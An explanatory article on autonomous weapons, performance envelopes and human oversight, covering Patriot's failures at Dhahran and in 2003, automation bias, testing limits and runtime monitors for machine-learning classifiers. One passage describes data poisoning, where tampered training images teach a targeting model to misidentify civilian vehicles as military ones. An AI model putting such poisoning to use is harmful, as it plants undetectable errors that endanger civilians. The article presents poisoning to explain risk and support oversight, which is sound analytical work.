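# Autonomous weapons near or beyond their performance envelope: how people can catch and correct machine failures

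## Autonomous weapons and the people who supervise them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which governs such weapons in the American armed forces. In the directive, selecting a target means identifying a particular object or group of objects for attack. States have not agreed on an international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The American definition depends mainly on what the operator does, not on how advanced the machine is, so it can include a missile battery from the 1980s and exclude a new drone that relies heavily on machine learning.

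An autonomous weapon's performance envelope is the range of conditions for which engineers designed it and in which tests have shown that it performs acceptably. Near the edge of that range or beyond it, the weapon may attack a person or object that its operator and commander did not intend to attack, which is called an unintended engagement. The usual safeguard is a human backstop, a person who is relied on to prevent or limit harm when the machine fails and who has the training, information, time and controls to do so. The Department of Defense uses a broad definition of failure that includes malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, decoys, operator mistakes and unanticipated battlefield situations.

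### Three arrangements

Patriot, an American air and missile defence system that the US Army first fielded in 1984, illustrates the main contrast because one battery can operate in two modes. In both, a radar detects objects in the sky, and software works out which of them are hostile and in what order to engage them. According to the Army field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the mode determines whether the system then carries out the engagements itself or waits for the operator to command them. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for some 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode the battery will not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it will fire unless an operator halts it.

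If an inattentive operator does nothing in semi-automatic mode, the weapon doesn't fire and a threat gets through, whereas in automatic mode it fires even if the software has misclassified the target.

US policy calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it may engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. People in the field often say that such a weapon has a "human in the loop". The category includes many missiles that steer themselves after launch, provided a person chose the target. A specific group could be one particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model. But the category can be hard to apply. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered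 by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the original approval still covers attacking them one by one.

A weapon that acts unless somebody stops it is operator-supervised, or "on the loop". The directive classes such weapons as autonomous because they can select and engage targets without further input, although everyday speech tends to treat them as less than autonomous. Unlike other autonomous weapons, they let operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

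A weapon is "out of the loop" when nobody can stop it. A recent example is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that circles in search of a target and then dives into it). According to Ukrainian intelligence, as relayed by Just Security, Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks radio control. Israel's Harpy drone, which seeks out and destroys enemy radars, arguably met the American definition of an autonomous weapon in the early 1990s. Public evidence about the use of such weapons is thin and sometimes contested. Analysts have described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone's use in Libya as fully autonomous, but its manufacturer disputes this.

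*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for air-defence commanders, reproduces a finer scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, with ten levels of automation. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6 it gives the operator "a restricted time to veto" before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts first and informs the person afterwards, if at all, and at level 10 it ignores the person. Patriot's two modes correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6. The time limit at level 6 is important because the operator can no longer veto the action once it runs out.

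How much control an operator has is partly a matter of choice. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, its chief executive described an operator who still makes the final decision on each target. Operators can also have less control in practice than they are supposed to. Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. He reports that officials have considered a rule of "positive human control" satisfied by little more than a person's presence at the console.

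American policy does not require any one of the three either. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A Congressional Research Service (2026) note on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic explains that a person can meet this requirement by assessing the environment and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. The definitions may change, because the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a presidential order for an updated directive.

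### What supervising a machine involves

Psychologists and engineers call the on-the-loop operator's job supervisory control. The machine runs the process from moment to moment, while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes when something goes wrong. According to Hawley and colleagues, Sheridan arrived at the idea through space flight. Controllers on the ground cannot steer a distant spacecraft in real time because signals can take minutes or hours to reach it, so he proposed dividing the control intelligence between them and the systems on board. He listed five functions that remain with the person: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result.

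The supervisor sees the process and acts on it through a computer. A Patriot crew, for example, watches symbols that the software has already classified, not the sky itself. If a classification is wrong, the main display is wrong too, and the crew needs another source of information to discover the error.

Supervisors need situation awareness, which the psychologist Mica Endsley defines as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning and projecting their status into the near future. An air-defence operator, for example, might see a track, understand that it is a friendly aircraft returning to base, and expect it to descend. An operator could also see the track without understanding what it is or anticipating what it will do. Hawley and colleagues write that automation does not remove the need for this awareness, and that poorly implemented automation makes it harder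 to maintain. People who fly or fire by hand gain much of it as they work, but people who monitor an automated system have to build it deliberately. When something abnormal happens, they tend to detect it later and take longer to regain control.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should have raised doubt. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who ran some of the early experiments on it, found that people who rely on automated decisions pay less attention to sources that contradict them. Training can strengthen this tendency. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the system's performance and found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the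 software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the war brought only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, a ratio the board put at 4,000 friendly to one enemy. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare misclassification has many chances to occur, so the crew's willingness to doubt the display matters a great deal.

Hawley and colleagues suggest that designers often keep a person in such a system because they first automate everything they can, then leave people the functions that are too hard or too expensive to automate. The person's presence is then justified as a "subsystem of last resort". But someone with no coherent work to do while the system runs normally is unlikely to perform well when they suddenly have to take over.

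### The four steps of a successful intervention

Suppose that a weapon has gone wrong and an unintended engagement is under way. For a person to prevent the harm, four things have to happen:

1. The person notices that something is wrong.
2. Enough time remains to decide and act before the weapon fires, or before a missile in flight is past recall.
3. The person judges correctly that this engagement should stop.
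4. The person uses a control that takes effect, so that the command reaches the weapon and the weapon responds.

If any one of these fails, the engagement goes ahead. The chance of success is therefore the chance that all four happen, which elementary probability theory writes as a product:

P(success) = P(notice) × P(in time | notice) × P(judge correctly | notice, in time) × P(control works | notice, in time, judge correctly)

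The vertical bar means "given". Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, the share of cases where that step succeeds out of those where every earlier step succeeded.

If each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time (an illustrative figure, not a measurement of any weapon), the person notices 900 of 1,000 failures, has enough time to respond to 810, judges 729 of those correctly, and has a control that works in 656. The person therefore stops about 66% of the failures (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the other 344 wrong engagements go through. To stop nine failures in ten, each step would have to succeed about 97.4% of the time.

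The product can never be larger than its smallest factor, so a weak step limits the overall chance of success. A better alarm, for example, helps little if the crew's abort command arrives too late. If three steps succeed 99% of the time and the fourth 50%, the overall chance is about 49%. Perfecting the three good steps would raise it only to 50%, whereas improving the weak one to 70% would raise it to about 68%.

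The probabilities are conditional, so the third factor is the probability that operators judge correctly after the problem has come to light, in whatever time is then left. Under fire that may be a few seconds. If a tester gives operators several minutes for each recorded case and finds that they judge 95% correctly, that figure can't simply be used as the third factor. Improving one step can also hurt another, because an operator who stops to double-check a track gains accuracy but loses time.

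The formula doesn't account for the harm of stopping a correct engagement. A crew that promptly aborted every shot would score very well but let every real missile through. Because the formula measures how well the crew intervenes once the machine has failed, a full assessment has to weigh that against the correct engagements the crew prevents.

The factors differ greatly across the three arrangements. When the weapon waits for approval, holding fire requires no action, so time and controls are seldom a problem and catching an error depends almost entirely on noticing and judging. An operator who approves whatever appears on the screen will not catch errors. When the weapon acts unless stopped, all four steps matter. When nobody can reach the weapon, the last factor is zero and so is the product, however alert the person is. People then have to exercise their judgement before launch, when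 they choose the weapon, place and time.

The formal ability to override is therefore a poor guide to whether a backstop exists. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* describes an Army Research Laboratory assessment of Patriot that identified loss of "effective control" as the main human shortfall, even though crews had an override throughout. The assessment used "effective control" to mean that the operators, not the automation, are the ultimate decision makers.

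### Why the reasons for autonomy make correction hard

Armed forces give targeting tasks to machines largely because a machine is faster than a person or can keep operating without a communications link to one. Both advantages make the machine harder to correct, because its supervisor has less time to step in or no link through which to do so.

Patriot has an automatic mode for speed. Hawley writes that the steps of a ballistic-missile engagement are too complex and too fast for people to take part in directly, and crews in the 1991 Gulf War switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scuds. A crew that cannot run the engagement by hand has to check what the machine is doing in the same short time. Vetoing an engagement is a much smaller task than running one, since it takes one decision and one command, but that decision still depends on situation awareness, and an operator who has lost it needs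 time to rebuild it.

A person with no communications link to a weapon can neither see what it is doing nor send it a command, so they cannot catch or correct its failures. The Congressional Research Service describes the ability to operate where communications are degraded or denied as the expected benefit of autonomous weapons, and the V2U reportedly operates this way.

The conflict is more severe in some situations than in others. Conditions in 2003 did not require Patriot to treat nearly every moment as a mass attack, and the Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control of the system's major actions. But Hawley warns that in a saturation attack, when many missiles arrive at once, operators who distrust the automation and supervise it too closely could be overwhelmed. A sensible compromise would let the crew adjust how closely it controls the system as the situation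 changes. Patriot's automatic mode made this difficult because it was mostly all-or-none, with few points at which a crew could influence the engagement logic while it ran.

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved revised targeting principles that describe a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. The principles also state that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. Bloomberg News reviewed them, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Asked about the report, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing present practice, while the passage on completely autonomous systems comes from a chapter on the future of targeting.

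## What a performance envelope is and how a weapon leaves it

The term "envelope" comes from aviation. An aircraft's flight envelope is the set of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvre loads at which it can fly safely. Flying too slowly stalls the wing, and flying too fast may cause the structure to fail. Engineers calculate these limits, and test pilots then approach them in small steps to check the calculations.

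The limits depend on one another. In a level turn banked at 60 degrees, the wing has to produce twice as much lift as in straight flight, and the stalling speed rises with the square root of that load. An aircraft that stalls at 100 knots in straight flight therefore stalls at about 141 knots in the turn, so 120 knots is fast enough for straight flight but too slow for the turn. Limits can combine in weapons too. A radar that works in heavy rain or under jamming may still fail when both occur at once.

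Makers of automated vehicles use a related idea, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a driving system is supposed to work. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city at up to 65 km/h, in any weather except snow. Unlike a flight envelope, it includes things that have no natural scale, such as the type of road or the presence of cyclists. It is partly a choice, since a company can rule out snow instead of making the vehicle able to drive in it. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest adding a safety margin so that the system can handle somewhat more than its users expect to need, but they say how to validate such domains is still an open research question.

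### The dimensions of a weapon's envelope

A weapon's envelope has physical limits like an aircraft's and categories like a vehicle's. It also has to allow for an enemy who wants the weapon to fail. The main dimensions are these:

| Dimension | Example of a change that could take a weapon outside its envelope |
|---|---|
| Target types | A system meant for aircraft faces ballistic missiles |
| Clutter | Terrain, birds or debris return signals that resemble a target |
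| Weather and light | Fog or snow hides the features that the software relies on |
| Sensor health | Dirt covers a lens, or part of a radar stops working |
| Jamming and deception | An enemy drowns out a signal or transmits a false one |
| Communications | The link to the operator or headquarters slows down or breaks |
| Friendly and civilian traffic | Airliners, friendly aircraft or refugees appear among the targets |
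| Tempo | Objects arrive faster than the software or the crew can deal with them |

Unlike the others, traffic can make a weapon unacceptable without making it less accurate. In the 2003 Iraq war the coalition had about 60 Patriot fire units in the field, and the Defense Science Board estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Suppose the software wrongly classed one such observation in a million as hostile. A mistake would be very unlikely in a quiet theatre with 10,000 observations, but crews should expect about three mistakes in three million. So a statement of the envelope needs to specify what performance is acceptable for the amount of traffic the weapon will meet.

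### The designed, tested and authorised envelopes

The conditions in which a weapon "works" can mean three different things. The designed envelope is the range of conditions that engineers intended the weapon to handle. The tested envelope is the range in which trials have shown acceptable performance. The authorised envelope is the range in which policy and orders allow people to use the weapon. The performance envelope, as defined earlier, is the overlap between the designed and tested envelopes. Ideally, the authorised envelope lies entirely within that overlap.

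The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires commanders to use a weapon in a manner consistent with its design, testing, certification and approval, and with its operators' training. The weapon must also complete each engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. Scharre (2023), a former Pentagon official who worked on its policies for autonomous systems, notes that the earlier version of the directive limited only the time. The 2023 version added the geographic limit and allowed for other limits. It also required testing and training to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function properly, rather than to "ensure" that it will. The new standard is weaker but probably more realistic, since no test programme can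 cover every condition.

The authorised envelope is sometimes smaller than what the machine can do. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing their data link, but Just Security reports that human operators largely piloted them and gave up control only for the final dive. According to Just Security, some weapons capable of full autonomy are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. In those cases an order can enlarge the authorised envelope overnight without any new evidence from testing.

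The opposite gap, where people use equipment in conditions where it has already failed, is more dangerous. Military aircraft carry a device called identification friend or foe, which answers a coded radio query to show that the aircraft is friendly. The Defense Science Board found that the version in use in 2003, Mode IV, performed very poorly. The armed forces had taken it to war even though it had performed just as poorly in many training exercises. The board was therefore not surprised by the poor performance, but it was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix.

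An urgent military need can widen this gap, because senior officials can then ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the high-level review that some autonomous weapons require. In that review, officials would normally check before fielding that the weapon had been tested under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. A new war is a likely occasion for a waiver, and it's also when conditions are most likely to differ from those in past tests.

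### Four ways out of the envelope

**The surroundings change.** A weapon can leave its envelope without malfunctioning or even moving. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), charts causes of failure that experts discussed at a meeting that April. Several concern events after launch, when the environment may change or lethal force may no longer be justified. Civilian objects may also look like targets to the weapon's sensors. A drone that circles for an hour leaves much more time for conditions to change than a missile that arrives in 30 seconds, so a decision that was correct at launch may be wrong by the time the drone attacks.

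**An adversary changes the conditions.** An enemy will look for a weapon's weak points and has several ways to exploit them. UNIDIR lists jamming, spoofing (sending false signals), hacking and "behavioural hacking", in which an enemy exploits the way a system predictably reacts. Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that operators can control an autonomous system only if they can predict its behaviour, including the conditions under which it will fail. But an enemy who can make the same prediction can bring those conditions about. Average error rates from testing are therefore a poor guide to how often a weapon will fail in combat, because an enemy will try to cause the rare failures as often as possible.

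An attack can also begin before anyone fields the weapon. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal engagements) describes "data poisoning" in a 2026 paper. An attacker tampers with a targeting model's training images so that it learns, for example, to misidentify civilian vehicles as military ones. The model then runs as trained, and neither it nor its operator can detect the problem in real time. If the testers did not try the affected vehicles, they would have set the limits of the tested envelope incorrectly from the start.

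**A component degrades.** A worn sensor, a weak radio link or a drifting clock can shrink the envelope even when the weapon's surroundings stay the same. UNIDIR points out that a failed system may keep running but behave very differently. This is often worse for the supervisor than a complete shutdown, because a plausible false track is harder to notice than a blank screen. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference in the radar produced such a track before a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F-18 in 2003.

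**People give the weapon a new task.** UNIDIR's chart lists "user creativity/innovation" as a cause of failure, and soldiers often have good reasons to improvise. A key concern for Larwood and colleagues is that people can easily use AI-enabled systems beyond the scope of their design, where significant failures can occur. The American directive requires a new approval when a weapon's mission, environment or targets change substantially. But people can change how they use a weapon without modifying it. The Army upgraded Patriot for its new task against ballistic missiles, but crews in 1991 didn't have to alter the system to keep it running for days in one place.

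### A gradual decline: Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have intercepted it did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by US congressional auditors, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

Patriot's designers had expected it to operate in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. They also expected it to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf it defended fixed sites against Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5, and some batteries ran for days.

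To follow a target, the software predicted where it would appear next and searched only that part of the sky, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the target's speed and the time. The computer counted time in whole tenths of a second, and its 24-bit registers lost a little precision when converting the count to a decimal. By GAO's figures, the error was less than a ten-millionth of a second per tick, but it accumulated over the 3.6 million ticks in 100 hours.

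| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The shift was proportional to both the running time and the target's speed. The flaw hardly mattered in the conditions the designers had in mind, because the shift would have been only two-fifths as large against a Mach 2 aircraft, and a battery that shut down every few hours to move would have reset its clock each time.

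The Army had a warning two weeks before the attack. Israeli crews, who recorded their batteries' data, reported that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system would lose a Scud at a shift of 50%, and because the drift was steady, it would reach that point after 20 hours (8 × 50/20). Restarting the system would clear the error in 60 to 90 seconds. Army officials did not calculate the 20-hour limit. They assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long, and on 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Alpha Battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, and the corrected software reached the battery the next day.

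The failure at Dhahran was a missed target, not an unintended engagement, but it is a clear case of gradual decline. Engineers could measure the clock error, which grew by the same small amount every hour, and they could have calculated in advance when it would become serious. Gradual decline gives people a chance to set a limit and stay inside it, provided someone does that calculation. It can still end abruptly, as it did when the shift passed a threshold and the battery could no longer track a Scud.

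### Brittleness and learned recognition

Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance in unusual or ambiguous conditions, which Hawley describes as a machine's inability to handle such situations reliably. In his account, algorithms work in black and white, leaving the grey cases to human operators, if they have the time and expertise. Scharre gives the example of an alarm clock set to p.m. instead of a.m. It goes off exactly as set and lacks the common sense to recognise the mistake.

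Larwood and colleagues say designers can ask whether performance degrades gracefully for inputs near the edge of the design domain or slightly outside it. Their example is a simple form of reinforcement learning that stores what it learns in a lookup table. If a situation didn't occur in training, the table has no entry for it and the system has no basis for a response. A neural network always produces some response, which can make it harder to supervise.

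The reason lies in how such networks learn and answer. Engineers show the network a large number of labelled images, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. In use, a typical classifier computes a raw score for each class it knows, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose that it knows only tanks, trucks and buses, and the camera picks up a tracked combine harvester. The harvester's tracks and long unloading pipe might produce raw scores of 5 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for bus. The standard conversion raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

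e⁵ / (e⁵ + e¹ + e⁰) = 148.4 / 152.1 ≈ 98%

The display would then show a tank with 98% confidence. That percentage compares "tank" with "truck" and "bus". It doesn't measure whether the network was trained on images of harvesters, so the operator can't tell from it that the image is unfamiliar. Engineers can add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, but such detectors also make errors.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use. The network may still do well after such a shift if the features it learned carry over, but neither its developers nor its operators can reliably tell in advance whether they will. Larwood and colleagues describe the relation between memorising training examples and generalising beyond them as a challenging open problem in deep learning.

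A recent military example concerns Maven, the Pentagon's project for finding objects of interest in drone footage and other imagery. According to ARI, the data that first trained its image recognition came from American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine, American personnel tried to use Maven to monitor refugee movements and found that it was not useful there. Developers then added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. ARI takes the story from a March 2026 podcast and gives no error rates, so it shows that the problem occurs in military systems but not how large it is. It also shows that retraining can extend an envelope to a new region. Training on more varied images also extends the envelope, although no set of images includes every condition.

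Small changes to a scene can matter as much as a move to a new country. ARI cites a demonstration in which researchers put adhesive tape on a stop sign and an image-recognition system confidently classified it as a speed-limit sign. The tape does not look like a difficult condition, and most people would still have seen a stop sign. This suggests that the edge of a learned system's envelope may not be where a human supervisor expects, which makes it hard to write a useful instruction such as "do not use in fog".

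ARI argues that this sets machine learning apart from older weapons such as Patriot, which follow fixed rules that engineers can trace after an accident. The difference matters to investigators and to engineers who want to correct the fault, but it matters less to an operator with a few seconds to decide, which is too little time to trace rules. Patriot's rules were also brittle, as its early history shows.

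### How Patriot inherited its automatic mode

A systems engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was nearly autonomous, in that the computer controlled the battle once people had given permission to start.

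Hawley considers this a reasonable choice for Safeguard, which was meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Very little friendly or civilian traffic travels at that height, and a wrong interception would have done little harm compared with a nuclear warhead getting through. Safeguard's users could therefore accept a high risk of error.

Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where radar picks up friendly fighters, airliners, drones and cruise missiles, and it's much easier to mistake one for another. It used the other system's engagement logic without the conditions that had made that logic acceptable. Of the dimensions above, clutter, target types and traffic all changed at once, and the acceptable rate of error fell as well.

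The Army had evidence of this before it fielded the system. Some officers in the late 1970s and early 1980s wanted automatic to be the preferred mode. Early results from development studies that Hawley took part in during those years supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against conventional air threats because the algorithms were too brittle. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the tactical guidance was not to use automatic mode. The designers had kept it because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. So the authorised envelope was at first narrower than the system's capabilities, and it was correctly set.

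From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and in 1991 crews switched to automatic mode for this task. There was a good case for the change, because ballistic missiles resemble Safeguard's intended target much more than aircraft do. But friendly aircraft shared the sky, and Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in which automatic mode misidentified them. He writes that the Army's satisfaction with Patriot's performance turned into complacency and then into unwarranted reliance on automatic mode. He argued for caution in 1992, but this had no effect, and Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

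Most of this history comes from one participant, who wrote decades later and whose own warnings it supports. However, the Defense Science Board's criticism of Patriot's largely automatic operation in 2003 is consistent with this account.

### Why tests cannot cover the whole envelope

The number of combinations to test grows very quickly as conditions are added, which limits how much more testing can help. Five conditions (clutter, weather, jamming, communications and friendly traffic), each with four levels from mild to severe, give 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 combinations. A programme with 50 live firings, each under a different combination, would try fewer than 5% of them. A sixth condition with four levels would raise the total to 4,096.

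Trying a combination once also proves little. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, testers need about 299 trials in a row without an error, because a weapon with a 1% error rate would pass that many only about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). Testing all 1,024 combinations this way would take more than 306,000 trials.

By choosing trials carefully, testers can include every possible pair of levels, such as severe jamming with heavy clutter, in just 16 trials. That would expose many faults that arise when two conditions meet, but the 16 trials contain only a quarter of the 640 possible combinations of three conditions. Simulation can cover far more, provided that the people who build it know how the conditions interact. Scharre doubts that anyone can know this fully for a complex weapon, because its parts can interact with each other and with the environment in too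 many ways. He thinks the risks of very simple autonomous weapons may be manageable if operators use them only in limited, controlled settings.

Gaps in testing would matter less if weapons rarely left their envelope. But even rare departures can account for a large share of the errors. Suppose that a weapon makes a wrong identification in 1% of uses inside its envelope and 20% of uses outside it, and that 5% of all uses are outside. These figures are illustrative. In 10,000 uses:

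- 9,500 are inside the envelope and produce 95 errors (9,500 × 0.01).
- 500 are outside it and produce 100 errors (500 × 0.20).

Just over half of the errors, 100 out of 195, come from 5% of uses. Commanders relying on tests done only inside the envelope would have expected about 100 errors in total, roughly half the real number.

By the same arithmetic, if engineers halved the error rate inside the envelope, the total would fall from 195 to about 148. Halving the number of uses outside the envelope would reduce the total by the same amount, and that may require only a clearer limit on use and a crew that knows when the weapon has reached it.

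These totals do not show when the errors would occur, and the ones outside the envelope are unlikely to be spread evenly over time. Weapons of the same type share software, and Scharre warns that large numbers could fail simultaneously. If all 500 uses outside the envelope took place in one operation, in a region the weapon's developers had never considered, about 100 wrong identifications could occur within days, after the weapon had seemed reliable for a long time.

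## Noticing that the weapon has left its envelope

A crew can find out that its weapon has left the envelope from an automatic warning or by noticing themselves that something is wrong. Engineers call software that checks a system while it operates a runtime monitor. A monitor has to make people suspicious early enough to act, but rarely enough that they still pay attention, and it can do this without finding the cause of the trouble.

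### Limits, self-tests and disagreeing sensors

The simplest monitors check limits that the crew enters before launch, such as the corners of the permitted area and the time permission ends. The software keeps comparing the weapon's position and clock with these limits and warns the crew when the weapon gets close to one. The comparison has to allow for navigation error. If the position could be wrong by 300 metres, the warning has to start at least 300 metres inside the boundary. An enemy who feeds the weapon false satellite signals can also make it appear to be inside the permitted area when it is far outside.

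Such rules are easy to test and explain. A counter that warned Patriot crews after 15 hours of continuous running would have caught the clock drift at Dhahran. But somebody has to know the limit, and the machine needs a measurement to compare with it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The operating conditions required clear daylight, but the images came without weather records, so the monitor could check only the aircraft's position and angle.

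In a sensor self-test, the machine feeds a known signal into a component and compares the output with what it should be. A radar can inject an artificial echo at a known range and check that the receiver reports it there. This finds dead and worn parts, but it doesn't detect when a working receiver picks up interference and reports it as a target. By Hawley's account, that happened before a Patriot shot down a Navy F-18 in 2003. The test results also have to reach the people who make decisions, and on the cruiser USS Gettysburg equipment faults went unreported.

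A crew can check two sensors against each other if they measure the same thing by different means. Suppose a radar and a laser rangefinder each measure distance with a standard deviation (a typical error) of 20 metres. The difference between their readings then has a standard deviation of about 28 metres (20 × √2). Chance alone would produce a gap of 90 metres only about once in 700 comparisons, so a gap that large is a sign that something is wrong, though it doesn't show which sensor is at fault. The method fails when the sensors share a weakness. Two cameras in the same fog may well make the same error, leaving no gap for the crew to notice.

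### Why a confidence score is not enough

People can't rely on a classifier's confidence to fall when it meets something unfamiliar, because the percentage only compares the classes that the network knows, as the harvester example showed. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) tested a classifier on photographs of 50 aircraft variants that it knew and 50 that it didn't. Among the unknown aircraft for which the classifier's confidence was 90% or more, a plain confidence threshold accepted 86.9% as known variants, although it was strict enough to reject 47.5% of the known aircraft.

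Replacing an older image-recognition network with a stronger one raised the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and labelled correctly from 10.1% to 49.5%. But the share of high-confidence unknowns that it accepted also rose, from 48.4% to 86.9%. The study's own method also checks whether the image lies close to the training images of the class that the classifier proposes. This reduced wrong acceptances to 7.1%, but it also rejected 69.8% of the known aircraft, which few crews would tolerate.

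### How a detector of unfamiliar inputs works

A detector of unfamiliar inputs measures how far a new input lies from the training data. A classic score for this is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the measurements normally vary together. Suppose that engineers describe each image by its brightness and its contrast, and that in the training images the two tend to rise together, with a correlation *r* of 0.8. For a new image, let *u* and *v* be the number of standard deviations by which its brightness and contrast differ from their averages. The squared distance is:

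D² = (u² − 2ruv + v²) / (1 − r²)

If an image's brightness and contrast are both 1.5 standard deviations above average, its score is (2.25 − 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 2.5. If the brightness is 1.5 standard deviations above average but the contrast is 1.5 below, the score is (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 22.5. Neither measurement is remarkable by itself, but a bright image with little contrast, which fog could produce, is rare in the training data.

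The engineers then choose a threshold, and the software raises an alarm when the score exceeds it. If the two measurements follow bell curves in the familiar images, the share of those images that score above a threshold *t* is e^(−t/2). Suppose also that the unfamiliar images have the same averages but scatter three times as widely. The share of them above the threshold is then e^(−t/18), and the trade looks like this:

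| Threshold for D² | False alarms among familiar images | Misses among unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 10% | 23% |
| 6.0 | 5% | 28% |
| 9.2 | 1% | 40% |
| 13.8 | 0.1% | 54% |

Moving the threshold can't reduce both false alarms and misses at once. Engineers can estimate false alarms from data they already have, but misses depend on images they haven't collected and may not have imagined. They usually set the threshold by how many false alarms they can accept, and learn the miss rate later.

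A system that searches a scene has to mark an object before it can score it. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that the standard measures can't show when such a system ignores unfamiliar objects altogether. For example, if the software never marked a column of refugees, it would produce no score for them and raise no alarm.

### What tests in 2025 and 2026 found

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors for runway software on 2,212 synthetic runway images. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within limits. The second checked whether four simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, fell within the range of the training images. The third compared the network's internal values with those it had produced when it was right. The software made an error on about 20% of the images. Together, the monitors caught about half of these errors,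 but they also rejected correct results on 31% of all images.

In other words, they rejected 48% of the images that the software got wrong and 39% of those it got right. The monitor of internal values was best at telling the two apart, rejecting 20% of the wrong results and 8% of the right ones. A monitor that rejected images at random would reject equal shares of both, so the gain from all three is small. Part of the problem is that leaving the envelope and making an error are different events, and the software handled many unusual images correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors that reject so many correct results are not yet good enough for safety-critical use.

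In images with artificial fog, the check on image properties caught 96% of the runway software's errors when the fog was heavy but only 37% when it was light. A person would notice heavy fog without the check. The software made errors on 24% of the light-fog images, a higher rate than on clear images.

Slow changes are a similar problem. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a program that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft. The detectors were fitted to 30 normal flights, then tested on nine kinds of fault, with 20 flights for each. Each fault began a third of the way into the flight. For a sudden switch in the spacecraft's readings, a threshold that caught 95% of abnormal moments gave false alarms on only 0.6% of normal ones, and the alarm came at once. For a gradual drift in the way the craft moved, the best detector gave false alarms on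 48.7% of normal moments when set to catch 95% of abnormal ones.

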